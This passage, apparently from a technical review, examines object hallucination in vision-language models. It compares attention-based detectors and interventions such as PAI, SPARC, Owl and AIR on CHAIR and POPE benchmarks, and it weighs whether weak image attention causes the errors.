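CADMP also did better than SVAR on POPE, but it had little advantage over the entropy of the model's output probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that uses no attention weights. Its AUROC was higher than entropy's for LLaVA-1.5 (81.4% against 81.1%) and Qwen2.5-VL (82.5% against 80.8%), but lower for InternVL2.5 (81.1% against 83.2%). On similar questions about images from Pascal VOC, another set of labelled photographs, CADMP beat entropy by 1 to 9 points. It did less well when trained on one dataset and tested on another.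 For LLaVA-1.5, its AUROC on POPE fell to 74.8% when Wen and colleagues trained the detector on Pascal VOC.

For captions, the best available evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who tested related detectors by deleting or replacing earlier sentences. One of these detectors, Contextual Lens, compares the vectors of the object word and the image tokens, much like the similarity score of Nguyen and colleagues. Position accounted for only about 20% of the change in Contextual Lens's score, compared with 93% for SVAR and about 67% for GLSim, which combines a similar comparison with a measure of how well the object fits the whole scene.

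Internal confidence didn't change. It uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption and can't attend to it, so neither position nor repetition can affect the score. This is encouraging for the consistency check, which uses the same tokens, but the check selects its three tokens by attention, and that selection can change with position. If attention concentrates on uninformative patches late in a caption, the check could flag a real object just because it is mentioned late.

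Internal confidence is independent of position, but it isn't a strong detector on its own. On first mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions, its AUROC was 78.6%, compared with 83.4% for position alone, and it also did worse than position for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. It is useful because it adds different information. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, a classifier using position, SVAR, PAS, Contextual Lens and GLSim had an average precision of 0.61 for hallucinated objects. Adding internal confidence raised this to 0.66, and adding two measures based on output probabilities raised it to 0.71.

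Chen, Yang and colleagues also split the hallucinations by whether the model still predicted the word when a grey image replaced the original. When the word persisted, which suggests that it came from the language prior, detectors based on internal signals, including internal confidence and Contextual Lens, clearly beat those based on output probabilities. They had no consistent advantage when the word depended on the image. This fits the consistency check's weakness with misperceived objects, where the image token and the word can reflect the same mistake.

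The position-matched test of HaloProbe by Zohrabi and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of attention patterns in captions. But it didn't control for repetition or separate the entropy of attention from its amount and the model's confidence. No one has published a comparison of first mentions at matched positions for the consistency check, the dispersion score, Laplacian energy or CADMP. Chen, Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new detector at least report how well position alone performs on the same captions.

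## Does strengthening attention to the image reduce hallucination?

Strengthening attention to the image usually reduces hallucination, at least in captions from older models such as LLaVA-1.5, where the best-known methods roughly halve the share of captions with a hallucinated object. But the captions also tend to name fewer of the objects in the image, and too strong a boost ruins the text. Strengthening attention only to certain patches or in certain heads partly avoids these problems.

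### Raising the scores of image tokens

IKOD raises the image's share of attention by merging earlier text. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, raised it directly. They had noticed that a model often repeats a hallucination even without the image. When it receives only the caption's text up to the false object, it names the same object again. They call this text inertia. Their method, PAI, counters it in two ways at each step:

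1. In each head, PAI replaces every image token's score s, before the softmax, with s + α|s|. It leaves the early layers alone.
2. It runs the model a second time without the image. It multiplies the ordinary predictions by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the predictions without the image, which penalises words that the text alone suggests.

Adding 0.7 to a score roughly doubles the token's weight before rescaling, because e^0.7 is about 2. Suppose a head gives the image 20% of its attention and every image score rises by 0.7. The image's part of the softmax total doubles from 20 units to 40 while the text's part stays at 80, so the image's share rises to 40/120, or about 33%.

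PAI boosts some image patches more than others. With α at 0.5, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, an attention score of 4 becomes 6 and a score of 2 becomes 3, so the first patch goes from 7.4 times the weight of the second to 20 times. But scores of −4 and −2 become −2 and −1, so the worse match gets the larger increase and the weights become more even.

With greedy decoding on 500 COCO images, PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 46.6% to 24.8% for LLaVA-1.5, from 51.2% to 37.6% for Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.3% for MiniGPT-4. PAI improved results on POPE's yes/no questions only slightly. The improvement was larger when the model answered several questions in one conversation, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the longer text.

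The strength of the boost matters a great deal. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 in percent.

| α | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4 | 13.6 | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

At 0.7, the responses broke down and the researchers stopped the test. At 0.6, few captions contained a hallucinated object, but the captions had also lost much of their content. If precision is 100% minus CHAIR_I, the F1 scores correspond to a drop in recall from about 68% without the intervention to about 47%.

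Most of the benefit appears between 0.4 and 0.5, so a small difference in implementation could change the result considerably. This may be why later papers report CHAIR_S scores from 24% to 35% for PAI on LLaVA-1.5.

The attention boost accounts for most of PAI's reduction in hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. Jiang and colleagues applied the boost without the second run, in their own choice of layers, and measured a CHAIR_S of 26.6%, compared with 24.2% for full PAI and 53.0% for greedy decoding. In MiniGPT-4, the boost alone gave 30.2%, only slightly better than the 31.8% for greedy decoding, while full PAI reached 23.2%. Most of PAI's benefit for that model therefore seems to come from subtracting the text-only predictions, although the different choice of layers makes the comparison inexact.

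### Which layers to change

Jiang and colleagues also developed a variant of the boost. In their example attention maps, many heads attended to the bus when LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bus", but different heads attended to different objects when it hallucinated "people". They therefore wanted to favour patches on which the heads agree. For each image token, the variant adds the same amount in every head of a layer:

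new score = old score + α × (average of |s| over all heads in the layer)

Suppose a layer has four heads and α is 0.5. One patch scores 2 in every head, and another scores 4 in one head and 0 in the rest. PAI adds 1 to the first patch's score in every head, but adds 2 to the second patch's score only in the head where it scores 4. The variant adds 1 to the first patch's score and 0.5 to the second's in all four heads. But because the variant uses absolute values, a patch that scores −2 in every head gets the same boost as one that scores 2 in every head.

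The variant needs no second run of the model. Jiang and colleagues tested it in four ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5, with results in percent:

| Layers changed | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

Changing the middle layers gave the best result, as Jiang and colleagues expected from their account of visual information enrichment. But changing only the first five layers produced almost 80% of the reduction in CHAIR_S, and F1 rose slightly. Their account doesn't explain why the early layers work so well, here or in detection. Changing layers 19 to 26, the semantic refinement stage, left CHAIR_S almost unchanged, which is also surprising.

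The variant also reduced hallucination in other models. CHAIR_S fell from 49.8% to 25.8% for the larger LLaVA-1.5, compared with 33.0% under PAI, and from 57.6% to 23.8% for Shikra, compared with 38.6% under PAI. However, Shikra's F1 also fell, from 75.3% to 72.7%.

### What the captions leave out

F1 can stay nearly constant while precision rises and recall falls, so Jung and colleagues measured both precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5, using five samples of 500 COCO images. The table includes SPARC, their own method.

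| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 84.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| OPERA | 84.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| PAI | 90.6 | 72.4 | 80.5 |
| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

PAI made the captions more accurate but less complete. The share of named objects that were not in the image fell by about six percentage points, while the share of objects in the image that the captions missed rose by seven. OPERA barely changed either figure.

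To find out why PAI lowers recall, Jung and colleagues measured the distance between the model's attention maps for every pair of the first 100 tokens in a caption. This distance depends on how much attention has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. The distances were smaller with PAI, so the model kept attending to much the same places in the image. Visual sinks also received more attention relative to other image tokens.

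PAI's formula can produce both effects. It boosts the highest positive scores the most. If a visual sink has a high score at every step, PAI strengthens it each time, and attention is less likely to move to an object that the caption hasn't mentioned yet.

Jiang and colleagues' results at different length limits fit this explanation. The last column gives recall, estimated from their F1 and CHAIR_I scores, with precision again taken as 100% minus CHAIR_I.

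| Method | CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | CHAIR_S, 128 tokens | Estimated recall, 64 → 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 23.8% | 52.4% | 63% → 70% |
| PAI | 19.8% | 24.2% | 61% → 63% |
| Jiang and colleagues' variant | 18.2% | 24.8% | 61% → 64% |

Both methods prevent few hallucinations in the first 64 tokens and most of those in the next 64. But they also keep many real objects out of the later part of the caption. So some of the improvement occurs because the model stops introducing new objects, real or hallucinated.

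### Boosting only the patches that matter

SPARC tries to keep attention moving by strengthening only patches that have just become more relevant. For each generated token, it does the following:

1. It averages the attention on each image token over the heads of one layer, which is layer 20 for LLaVA-1.5.
2. It compares this attention with a running average of earlier steps. The most recent step makes up 90% of that average, so the comparison is mostly with the previous token.
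3. It selects image tokens whose attention exceeds the running average by more than 150%.
4. It multiplies the stored value vectors of the selected tokens by 1.1 in every layer.

A patch whose attention weight jumps from 0.002 to 0.006 is selected, but a visual sink that stays at 0.05 is not, because its attention doesn't rise. The increases accumulate, so a patch selected seven times contributes almost twice as much as before. This is meant to offset the fall in image attention as the caption grows.

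SPARC also differs from PAI in how it strengthens the image's influence. PAI changes attention scores before the softmax, so the text loses whatever weight the image gains. SPARC makes the value vectors of selected patches longer, which increases their contribution without directly reducing the weight on the text.

In the test above, SPARC improved precision by three points and recall by half a point. People who compared 100 captions of images from another dataset judged SPARC's more complete but slightly less accurate than the simple boost's. GPT-4o rated how well captions for the same dataset matched detailed human descriptions. SPARC raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 56.4 to 61.5, compared with 56.9 for PAI. The newer Qwen2-VL improved only from 78.3 to 79.7 with SPARC.

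### Damage to the writing

Another objection is that changing attention weights makes the text worse. Zohrabi and colleagues compared 500 LLaVA-1.5 captions with and without an attention intervention that they don't name:

| Measure, average per caption | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Share of redundant word pairs | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated passage, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

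In the worst examples, the model got stuck in a loop. One caption of a pan of food repeated "rice pilaf with rice" over and over. About six captions that looped until the 512-token limit would be enough to explain the increase in average length, but they couldn't explain the smaller vocabulary, so milder repetition must be more common.

Zheng and colleagues found the same fault in PAI. Its description of a harbour mentioned the docked boats and their colours in sentence after sentence. Such repetition can hide a loss of content, because a caption can stay the same length while naming fewer objects.

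The damage doesn't always show in a judge's ratings. In Liu and colleagues' test on 50 images, GPT-4V rated PAI's captions as more accurate for all three models, slightly more detailed for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and slightly less detailed for Shikra.

### Choosing or editing text instead

Zohrabi and colleagues avoid these problems by leaving the model unchanged and using their detector, HaloProbe, on its output. In one version, the model samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens each. HaloProbe checks the objects in each continuation, and the software keeps the one with the lowest score and repeats the process. The score is

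(hallucinated objects + their total confidence) − 0.1 × (real objects + their total confidence)

At equal confidence, one suspected hallucination lowers a continuation's score as much as ten real objects raise it. A continuation that names nothing therefore scores higher than one with a suspected hallucination and several real objects. Even so, F1 for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. The table compares CHAIR_S (%) for methods that consider five candidates.

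| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 52.0 | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| OPERA | 44.6 | 36.2 | 26.2 |
| PAI | 33.5 | 48.0 | 31.8 |
| HaloProbe | 25.2 | 19.6 | 10.3 |

HaloProbe's advantage over PAI is uncertain for LLaVA-1.5. Zohrabi and colleagues ran PAI themselves, but Liu and colleagues had reported 21.8% for PAI with beam search, better than HaloProbe's score. For the other two models, HaloProbe's results are also better than those in the original PAI paper. The OPERA figures come from the earlier study of that method, which used different images.

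HaloProbe also has an advantage over the other methods because it was trained on captions labelled with CHAIR, the same metric used to measure the results. The detector may have learned some of CHAIR's mistakes, and these results don't show how well it works for objects outside the 80 COCO categories. PAI and OPERA need no labelled captions, apart from any used to choose their settings.

In the second version, HaloProbe marks suspected hallucinations in a finished caption, and GPT-5 removes them with as few other changes as possible. With greedy decoding, this lowered CHAIR_S from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5, and from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL. F1 stayed the same or rose slightly. But the captions can become much shorter. One description of laptops on a kitchen counter shrank from 108 words to 44.

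### Newer methods that choose when or where to act

*Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) argues that a model can hallucinate by relying too heavily on either the image or the text. If so, applying the same boost to every token and head is unlikely to be best. Three newer methods use attention to decide when or where to intervene.

*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Owl. In each layer, Owl divides the average attention per image token by the average per text token. The softmax total cancels out, so a longer caption doesn't by itself lower this ratio, as long as new text tokens draw about as much attention as the old ones.

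Owl changes attention at every step, and makes a stronger change when a layer's ratio falls below that layer's threshold. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the ratios for hallucinated tokens, so about 80% of them fall below it. If the ratios for real objects overlap with those for hallucinated ones, many real objects will also fall below a threshold this high.

The edit uses two runs of the model. One raises the image scores and lowers the text scores, and the other does the opposite to bring out words that come from the language prior. Owl then calculates

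1.2 × log probability in the image-favouring run − 0.2 × log probability in the text-favouring run

Suppose the image-favouring run gives "ball" a probability of 0.30 and "racket" 0.25, while the text-favouring run gives them 0.60 and 0.10. The resulting scores are −1.34 for "ball" and −1.20 for "racket", so Owl outputs "racket".

Yu and colleagues report average caption length, so readers can check whether a drop in hallucinations is due only to shorter captions. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5, which are the best of 20 runs.

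| Method | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.4 | 16.4 | 108.7 |
| OPERA | 42.2 | 13.1 | 89.5 |
| PAI | 31.8 | 10.3 | 85.2 |
| Owl | 26.2 | 8.1 | 98.4 |

Owl's captions were 9% shorter than those from greedy decoding, and PAI's were 22% shorter. Yu and colleagues' description of Owl as preserving or even improving length is true only in comparison with the other interventions. Shorter text probably accounts for part of the fall in CHAIR_S. It is less likely to explain why CHAIR_I halved, especially since Owl did better than PAI even though its captions were longer. Yu and colleagues also found that strengthening image attention alone shortened the output, while strengthening text attention lengthened it and increased hallucination.

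Attention Imbalance Rectification (AIR) acts on only 20 attention heads. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found these heads by switching off one head at a time and measuring how much the probability of hallucinated words fell. In LLaVA-1.5, the 20 heads with the greatest effect gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head. Their attention patterns were also closer to those of Vicuna, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built.

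When one of these heads gives too much attention to text, AIR multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. This changes a ratio of 5.1 to 1 in favour of text into almost 7 to 1 in favour of the image. The test for too much text attention may make little difference, because the printed formula adds up the attention from every text position to all text tokens and compares the total with 0.3. That total would exceed 0.3 at practically every step unless the software averages it first.

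AIR also makes attention more even across tokens, but this reduces hallucination much less than the reweighting does. For LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 256 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 51.8% to 32.1% with reweighting alone, 48.6% with more even attention alone, and 28.8% with both. CHAIR_I fell from 13.7% to 8.6%.

AIR's reduction in hallucination doesn't seem to come from leaving out objects. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86, which implies that recall stayed at about 80%. The MM-Vet score also rose, from 27.6 to 32.0. AD-HH, an earlier method that also changes selected attention heads, lowered it to 23.5, so changing only a few heads doesn't by itself protect a model's other abilities.

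*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention only to help decide when to intervene. A small network estimates the risk of hallucination from features of recent tokens, including each head's attention to the image and the average attention to the prompt and to earlier generated text. When the estimated risk is high, the method switches on contrastive decoding, which penalises words that remain likely when the input is distorted or incomplete. This happens at about 70% of steps.

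Hu and colleagues tested HALMES in combination with five existing contrastive methods on two recent models. The table shows average CHAIR_S, in percent, on COCO images.

| Decoding | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 33.6 | 43.2 |
| Contrast at every step | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| Contrast when HALMES triggers it | 30.6 | 37.3 |

The captions mentioned about as many of the real objects as they did with contrast at every step, so the improvement didn't come from mentioning fewer real objects. On AMBER, HALMES lowered the average share of responses with hallucinations from 37.5% to 31.8% for InternVL3.5. For Qwen3-VL, the average hardly changed and stayed above the 35.6% for ordinary sampling.

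In a separate test on 100 COCO images, switching the contrast on at random for 70% of steps gave an average CHAIR_S of 36.9%, compared with 36.4% for contrast at every step and 32.4% with HALMES. The timing therefore matters, but the network could be choosing it based on position in the response. Hu and colleagues trained the network to separate the text before hallucinated objects from the text before real ones, and they left out every real object after the first hallucination in a response. The remaining real objects came even earlier than usual, which would make text length a stronger clue. A stricter control would switch the contrast on after a fixed number of tokens and keep it on.

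## Is weak image attention a cause of hallucination or a correlate?

Changing a model's attention changes what it writes, so attention can affect hallucination. But there is little evidence that most false objects arise because the model attends too little to the image. When researchers hide the image patches that a model attended to most while naming a false object, the object usually disappears from the next caption, which suggests that the model was using the image but misreading it. Other experiments trace errors to attention heads that copy information from the text into the prediction. In one experiment, image attention rose after the researchers switched those heads off, so the copying that caused the error may also have caused the low image attention.

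### Four explanations and their predictions

Models attend less to the image, on average, when they name hallucinated objects than when they name real ones. The simplest explanation is that the model attends too little to the image to get the information it needs to reject a false object. Alternatively, a strong language prior may cause both the error and the low attention. A model that relies on its earlier words may name a false object whatever the image shows, and it also attends more to those words.

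Earlier text could also draw attention away from the image and so cause later errors. An early false object might be especially harmful because later sentences build on it. Alternatively, the link between weak image attention and hallucination may only reflect that hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the caption.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deficit | Hallucinated objects get less image attention than real ones at the same position, and restoring the normal amount removes them |
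| Language prior | The false word stays probable without the image, and weakening the influence of the text removes it even if image attention stays the same |
| Distraction | Shortening or correcting the earlier text raises image attention and prevents later errors |
| Position | The difference in attention vanishes between objects at the same position |

These explanations can overlap. Distraction, for example, works by creating a deficit. Different hallucinations may also have different causes. Position explains the link between low attention and errors, but not the errors themselves.

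### Why boosting attention doesn't settle the question

Methods such as PAI reduce hallucination by strengthening image attention, but this doesn't show that the attention was too weak before. Suppose a model is choosing between "fork" and "plate". The text raises the logit of "fork" by 3 relative to "plate", and the image lowers it by 2, so the model favors "fork" by 1. If a boost doubles the image's contribution, the model favors "plate" by 1. The boost would correct the error even if the image's original contribution was normal and the text was unusually misleading.

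Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*. They point out that researchers who boost image attention typically assume it is too low without measuring it, then treat any reduction in hallucination as confirmation. Boosting attention to the image also reduces attention to the text, and these researchers haven't shown that the change to the text mattered less than the change to the image.

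In the IKOD measurements, image tokens received 17.8% of attention for hallucinated objects and 20.0% for real ones. Adding about 0.14 to every image score before the softmax would close that gap. PAI adds at least that much to any score larger than 0.7 when its strength α is 0.2, yet the large reductions in CHAIR_S came only when α was 0.5 or higher. This suggests that PAI works by giving the image much more influence than usual, not by correcting a small deficit, though the comparison is rough because the measured gap is an average over many heads and layers.

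Yu and colleagues make a stronger causal claim for Owl. They draw a causal graph in which the image and a visual prior affect the output through image attention, while the text and a language prior affect it through text attention. They then change both kinds of attention and describe this as an intervention in the sense of do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions. These rules are most useful when researchers can't intervene and must infer the effect from observations. Yu and colleagues can change the attention weights directly, so the calculus adds nothing to their experiment.

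Their measure of the total causal effect scores each caption +1 if its CHAIR score falls after the change and −1 otherwise, then averages these scores. If a boost improves 60 captions out of 100, the effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive value therefore means that boosting improved more than half of the captions, which is the same result that boosting experiments usually report.

To show that attention carries the effect of a language prior, Yu and colleagues would also have to show that the prior changed the attention, which the graph only assumes. The graph also assumes that priors affect the output only through attention weights. But a prior could also act through the feed-forward layers, which can store associations between words, or through value vectors. For example, the value vector of "broccoli" could favour "fork" even if the attention weight on "broccoli" is not unusually high.

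In the abstract of their paper on AIR, Sun and colleagues describe a "strong causal correlation" between attention imbalance and hallucination, but in the conclusion they mention only a correlation. Part of their evidence is that hallucinated words typically came within 15 tokens of a token that drew far more attention than its usefulness for predicting the next word would justify. In one caption, "car" and "vehicles" followed a line break whose share of the attention was 98 times its share of the useful information.

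This finding has the same weakness as OPERA's finding about stripes, because real objects may also come within 15 tokens of an imbalanced token. Another problem is that a token counts as imbalanced only if its ratio is more than one standard deviation above the average of the captions' highest ratios. If those highest ratios followed a bell curve, only about 16% of captions would contain an imbalanced token, whereas about half of LLaVA-1.5's captions contain a hallucination.

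Sun and colleagues switched off single attention heads and showed that certain heads contributed to the errors. Those heads favoured text much more than the 20 least influential heads, which gave text only 1.5 times as much attention as the image. But switching off a head removes everything it contributes, not just its imbalance, so the experiment doesn't show that the imbalance caused the errors. The relationship between imbalance and influence is still a correlation across heads.

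### Hiding the patches that the model attends to

If a model hallucinates because it gets too little information from the image, hiding more of the image shouldn't help. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this prediction with LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO images. For each hallucinated object, they found the patches with the most attention in layers 20 to 27, covered them in the image and generated a new caption. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the new captions.

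Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the errors that disappeared when patches were covered to visual uncertainty. Those patches were often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a "bowl" or a dark rectangle that it had called a "cell phone". They attribute the errors that remained to the language prior. When the original patches were covered, attention moved to different ones, which the logit lens correctly decoded as objects in the image, but the model still named the false object. They suggest that the model has learned to attend somewhere in the image before it names an object, even when the text determines the word. If so, an error can come from the language prior without any drop in image attention.

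Che, Liu and colleagues, in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025), found an even larger effect with their method, EAZY. They first looked for the layer that best shows where LLaVA-1.5 finds an object. In layers 10 to 25, more than 55% of the image attention for real objects fell inside the box annotators had drawn around the object, and the share was highest in layer 15. For hallucinated objects, attention often went to something related. For example, when the model named a baseball glove that wasn't there, it could be attending to the baseball.

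In its caption for a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, LLaVA-1.5 missed the kiwis and named apples and oranges that weren't there. Che and colleagues replaced the 14 image tokens with the most attention for these two words with zeros. The apples and oranges disappeared from the caption, and the kiwis appeared. Zeroing just three of the tokens had the same effect. The logit lens decoded those three as "apple" and "orange", so the wrong information was already in the image tokens.

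A repeat of the test used 200 COCO images chosen because they consistently led to hallucinations. Zeroing the five most attended tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74% of these objects. Zeroing eight tokens, about 1.4% of the total, removed about 80%, compared with about 10% when the same was done for real objects.

The comparison with real objects is limited because a real object often covers dozens of patches, so removing eight tokens leaves most of the evidence for it. The few real objects that disappeared tended to be small or near the edge of the image. A fairer comparison would use real objects as small as the ambiguous patches that led to the hallucinations.

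Some hallucinated objects may also have disappeared because the caption changed. Both experiments generate a new caption from the beginning, and a small early change can lead to different sentences later. Zeroing the same number of tokens at random positions would measure this effect. Che and colleagues instead tried different replacements at the same positions. Replacing tokens with copies of neighbouring ones removed 61% of the hallucinated objects, not far below the 74% for zeroing. Neighbouring tokens often contain similar information, so part of the effect could come from any disturbance to the input. However, the 200 images consistently produced hallucinations, so chance changes are a less likely explanation here than for ordinary captions.

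The full EAZY method had a smaller effect on ordinary images, partly because it must first detect which objects are hallucinated. CHAIR_S fell from 49.6% to 38.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 55.8% to 26.6% for Shikra. Covering the patches in the original image worked about as well as zeroing the tokens, which suggests that many of these errors come from how the patches look.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also treated the two types of error differently. They covered the misleading patches for errors of visual uncertainty. For errors that persisted, they added the logit-lens reading of the most attended patch to the model's prediction. CHAIR_S fell from 49.8% to 26.8%, compared with 29.8% for PAI in the same test. The captions mentioned as many of the objects in AMBER's images as before. A method can therefore reduce hallucination about as much as PAI does without directly raising the image's share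 of attention.

### Hallucinations that recur without the image

Text inertia is Liu and colleagues' finding that a model often repeats a false object when it is given the caption's text without the image. The model can't be misreading an image patch in these cases, because it has none, so the repeated errors seem to come from the language prior.

The two findings are compatible because the text inertia test keeps the caption's earlier words, while the masking tests have the model write them again. Suppose a model mistakes a dark patch for a phone and writes "a person is talking on a". The next word will probably be "phone" even if the image is then removed. Covering the patch before the caption begins could still prevent the error, because the model might never start that phrase. The same hallucination can therefore count as textual in the text inertia test and visual in the masking tests.

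For the same reason, the two-to-one ratio isn't a reliable estimate of how many errors come from the image and how many from the text. A hallucinated object may also remain in the output after masking because other ambiguous patches are still visible. Text inertia also needs to be compared with cases where the object is real, since "phone" would be just as predictable after those words if the phone were there.

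### Switching off individual heads

Intervening on attention heads can show which parts of the model contribute to an error. Some studies do this with ordinary captions or questions, while others put a false statement in the prompt and test whether the model accepts it. The table gives one result from each type of study.

| Study | Task | False statement in prompt? | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
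| Yang, Li and colleagues | Captions | No | LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 51.8% to 35.2% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Captions, yes/no questions | No | LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 52.8% to 34.2% |
| Jiang, Wu and colleagues | Questions | Yes | LLaVA-NeXT accepted the false premise in 22.4% of cases instead of 44.4% |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination* | Describing a given number of objects | Yes | LLaVA-OneVision repeated the false number in 1.4% of cases instead of 42.6% |

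*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how editing one module at a time changed the probability of hallucinated words. Attention modules contributed more to these words than feed-forward layers did, and the researchers identified specific hallucination heads. Their method, AD-HH, reduces the influence of text in those heads. The CHAIR result in the table comes from tests by Sun and colleagues.

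AD-HH has little effect on yes/no questions. In tests by Chan and colleagues, it changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by less than half a point on each of six benchmarks. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) also found differences between tasks. It reports that hallucination involves several routes (image to question, image to answer, and text to text) and that the route a model relies on depends on the format of the question and answer.

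Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, look inside each head. The output of a head is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into a part from the image and a part from the text. To measure the effect of each part, they consider how the log probability of the current word would change without it:

effect of the image part = log probability with both parts − log probability without the image part

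For example, suppose the log probability of "fork" is −0.5. Removing the image part of one attention head raises it to −0.3, and removing the text part lowers it to −1.1. The image part's effect is therefore −0.2 and the text part's is +0.6, so in this head the image makes "fork" less likely and the text makes it more likely. Testing every head this way would take about 2,000 extra runs of the model per word in LLaVA-1.5. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate all the effects at once from a gradient, and with their method generation takes 2.3 times as long as usual.

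The image's effect on a word can differ greatly from the attention the image receives. If a head gives two patches equal weight, and one raises the score for "fork" as much as the other lowers it, the image has no net effect on the word, however high its total attention. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high image attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for the image to influence the output.

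The method selects heads where the text and image parts have opposite effects and the text has much more influence. It then reduces the text part and leaves the image part unchanged. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_I fell from 15.9% to 11.2%, recall rose slightly from 77.3% to 77.8%, and the captions became a little longer. The method acts after the softmax, so it doesn't change the attention weights in those heads, although attention in later layers may change in response. This is better evidence for the language prior than boosting image attention would be, because it weakens the text without first giving the image more weight.

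The explanation that the text overrides the image still isn't fully convincing. If it were right, the method should work mainly in heads where the text supports the chosen word and the image opposes it. Weakening the text in only those heads gave a CHAIR_S of 34.7%, but doing so in only the heads with the reverse pattern gave almost the same result, 35.2%. The direction of the conflict therefore may not matter much.

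### Questions with a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used questions that assume something false about the image. They ran each of five models on the false question and on a neutral question about the same image. Using a technique called path patching, they then copied the output of one head from the neutral run into the false one and measured the change in

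log probability of the false answer − log probability of the true answer

If the false answer is three times as probable as the true one, the difference in their log probabilities is 1.10. If copying one head lowers the ratio to five to three, the difference falls to 0.51, so the original head contributed 0.59 to the error. Jiang, Wu and colleagues averaged over 256 examples to identify heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it. The total effect of the driving heads was about 1.5 times that of the resisting heads. The driving effect was also spread over more heads. The top five accounted for 14% of it, compared with 27% for the resisting effect.

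Switching off the driving heads made all five models accept false premises less often, with reductions ranging from 4.6 points for Qwen3-VL to 26.2 for InternVL3. Switching off the resisting heads had the opposite effect, and switching off the same number of random heads made little difference.

Attention patterns seem to be a poor guide to these roles. ASCD, which chooses heads by their attention, reduced hallucination in only one of the five models, InternVL3. That model's accuracy on neutral questions also fell, from 73.5% to 58.7%. But ASCD also changes the heads in a different way, so its choice of heads may not be the only reason for the poor results.

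*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured image attention after a similar intervention. The researchers selected images whose objects the model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three. The models often gave the right number anyway when there were two to four objects, but repeated the false number in up to 80–90% of cases when there were more.

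The researchers then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, which removes information specific to the input. In three models, doing this to 3 to 10 heads lowered the share of answers that repeated the false number from 43–64% to 1–10% and raised the share with the true number from 31–46% to 71–78%. Doing the same to other heads chosen at random from the same layers had only a small effect.

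In the layer with the largest change, image attention also rose, by 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision and by 4 to 5 points in the other two models. In LLaVA-OneVision, seven of the ten heads were in the first layer and the rise occurred in a later one. This order means that copying from the text in one layer can reduce attention to the image in the next ones, so low image attention would be partly a consequence of relying on the text. But choosing the layer with the largest change makes the effect look stronger than it is across the whole model, and the extra attention may still have helped the model correct the number.

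These results may not apply to ordinary captions, where the model writes the misleading text itself. The heads that copied false numbers seem to have little effect on answers to ordinary questions about objects, since changing them altered accuracy on POPE by at most one point.

### Attention absorbed by the system prompt

The system prompt, the fixed text before the image, also takes attention from the image and the question. Together with the beginning-of-sequence token, it often receives more than 70% of the attention, although it contains little useful information. Chan and colleagues tested whether this leaves too little attention for both the image and the question. In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5, they moved all attention from the system prompt to the image and the question, in proportion to their existing shares. A head that gave 70% to the system prompt, 10% to the image and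 20% to the question would then give 33% to the image and 67% to the question.

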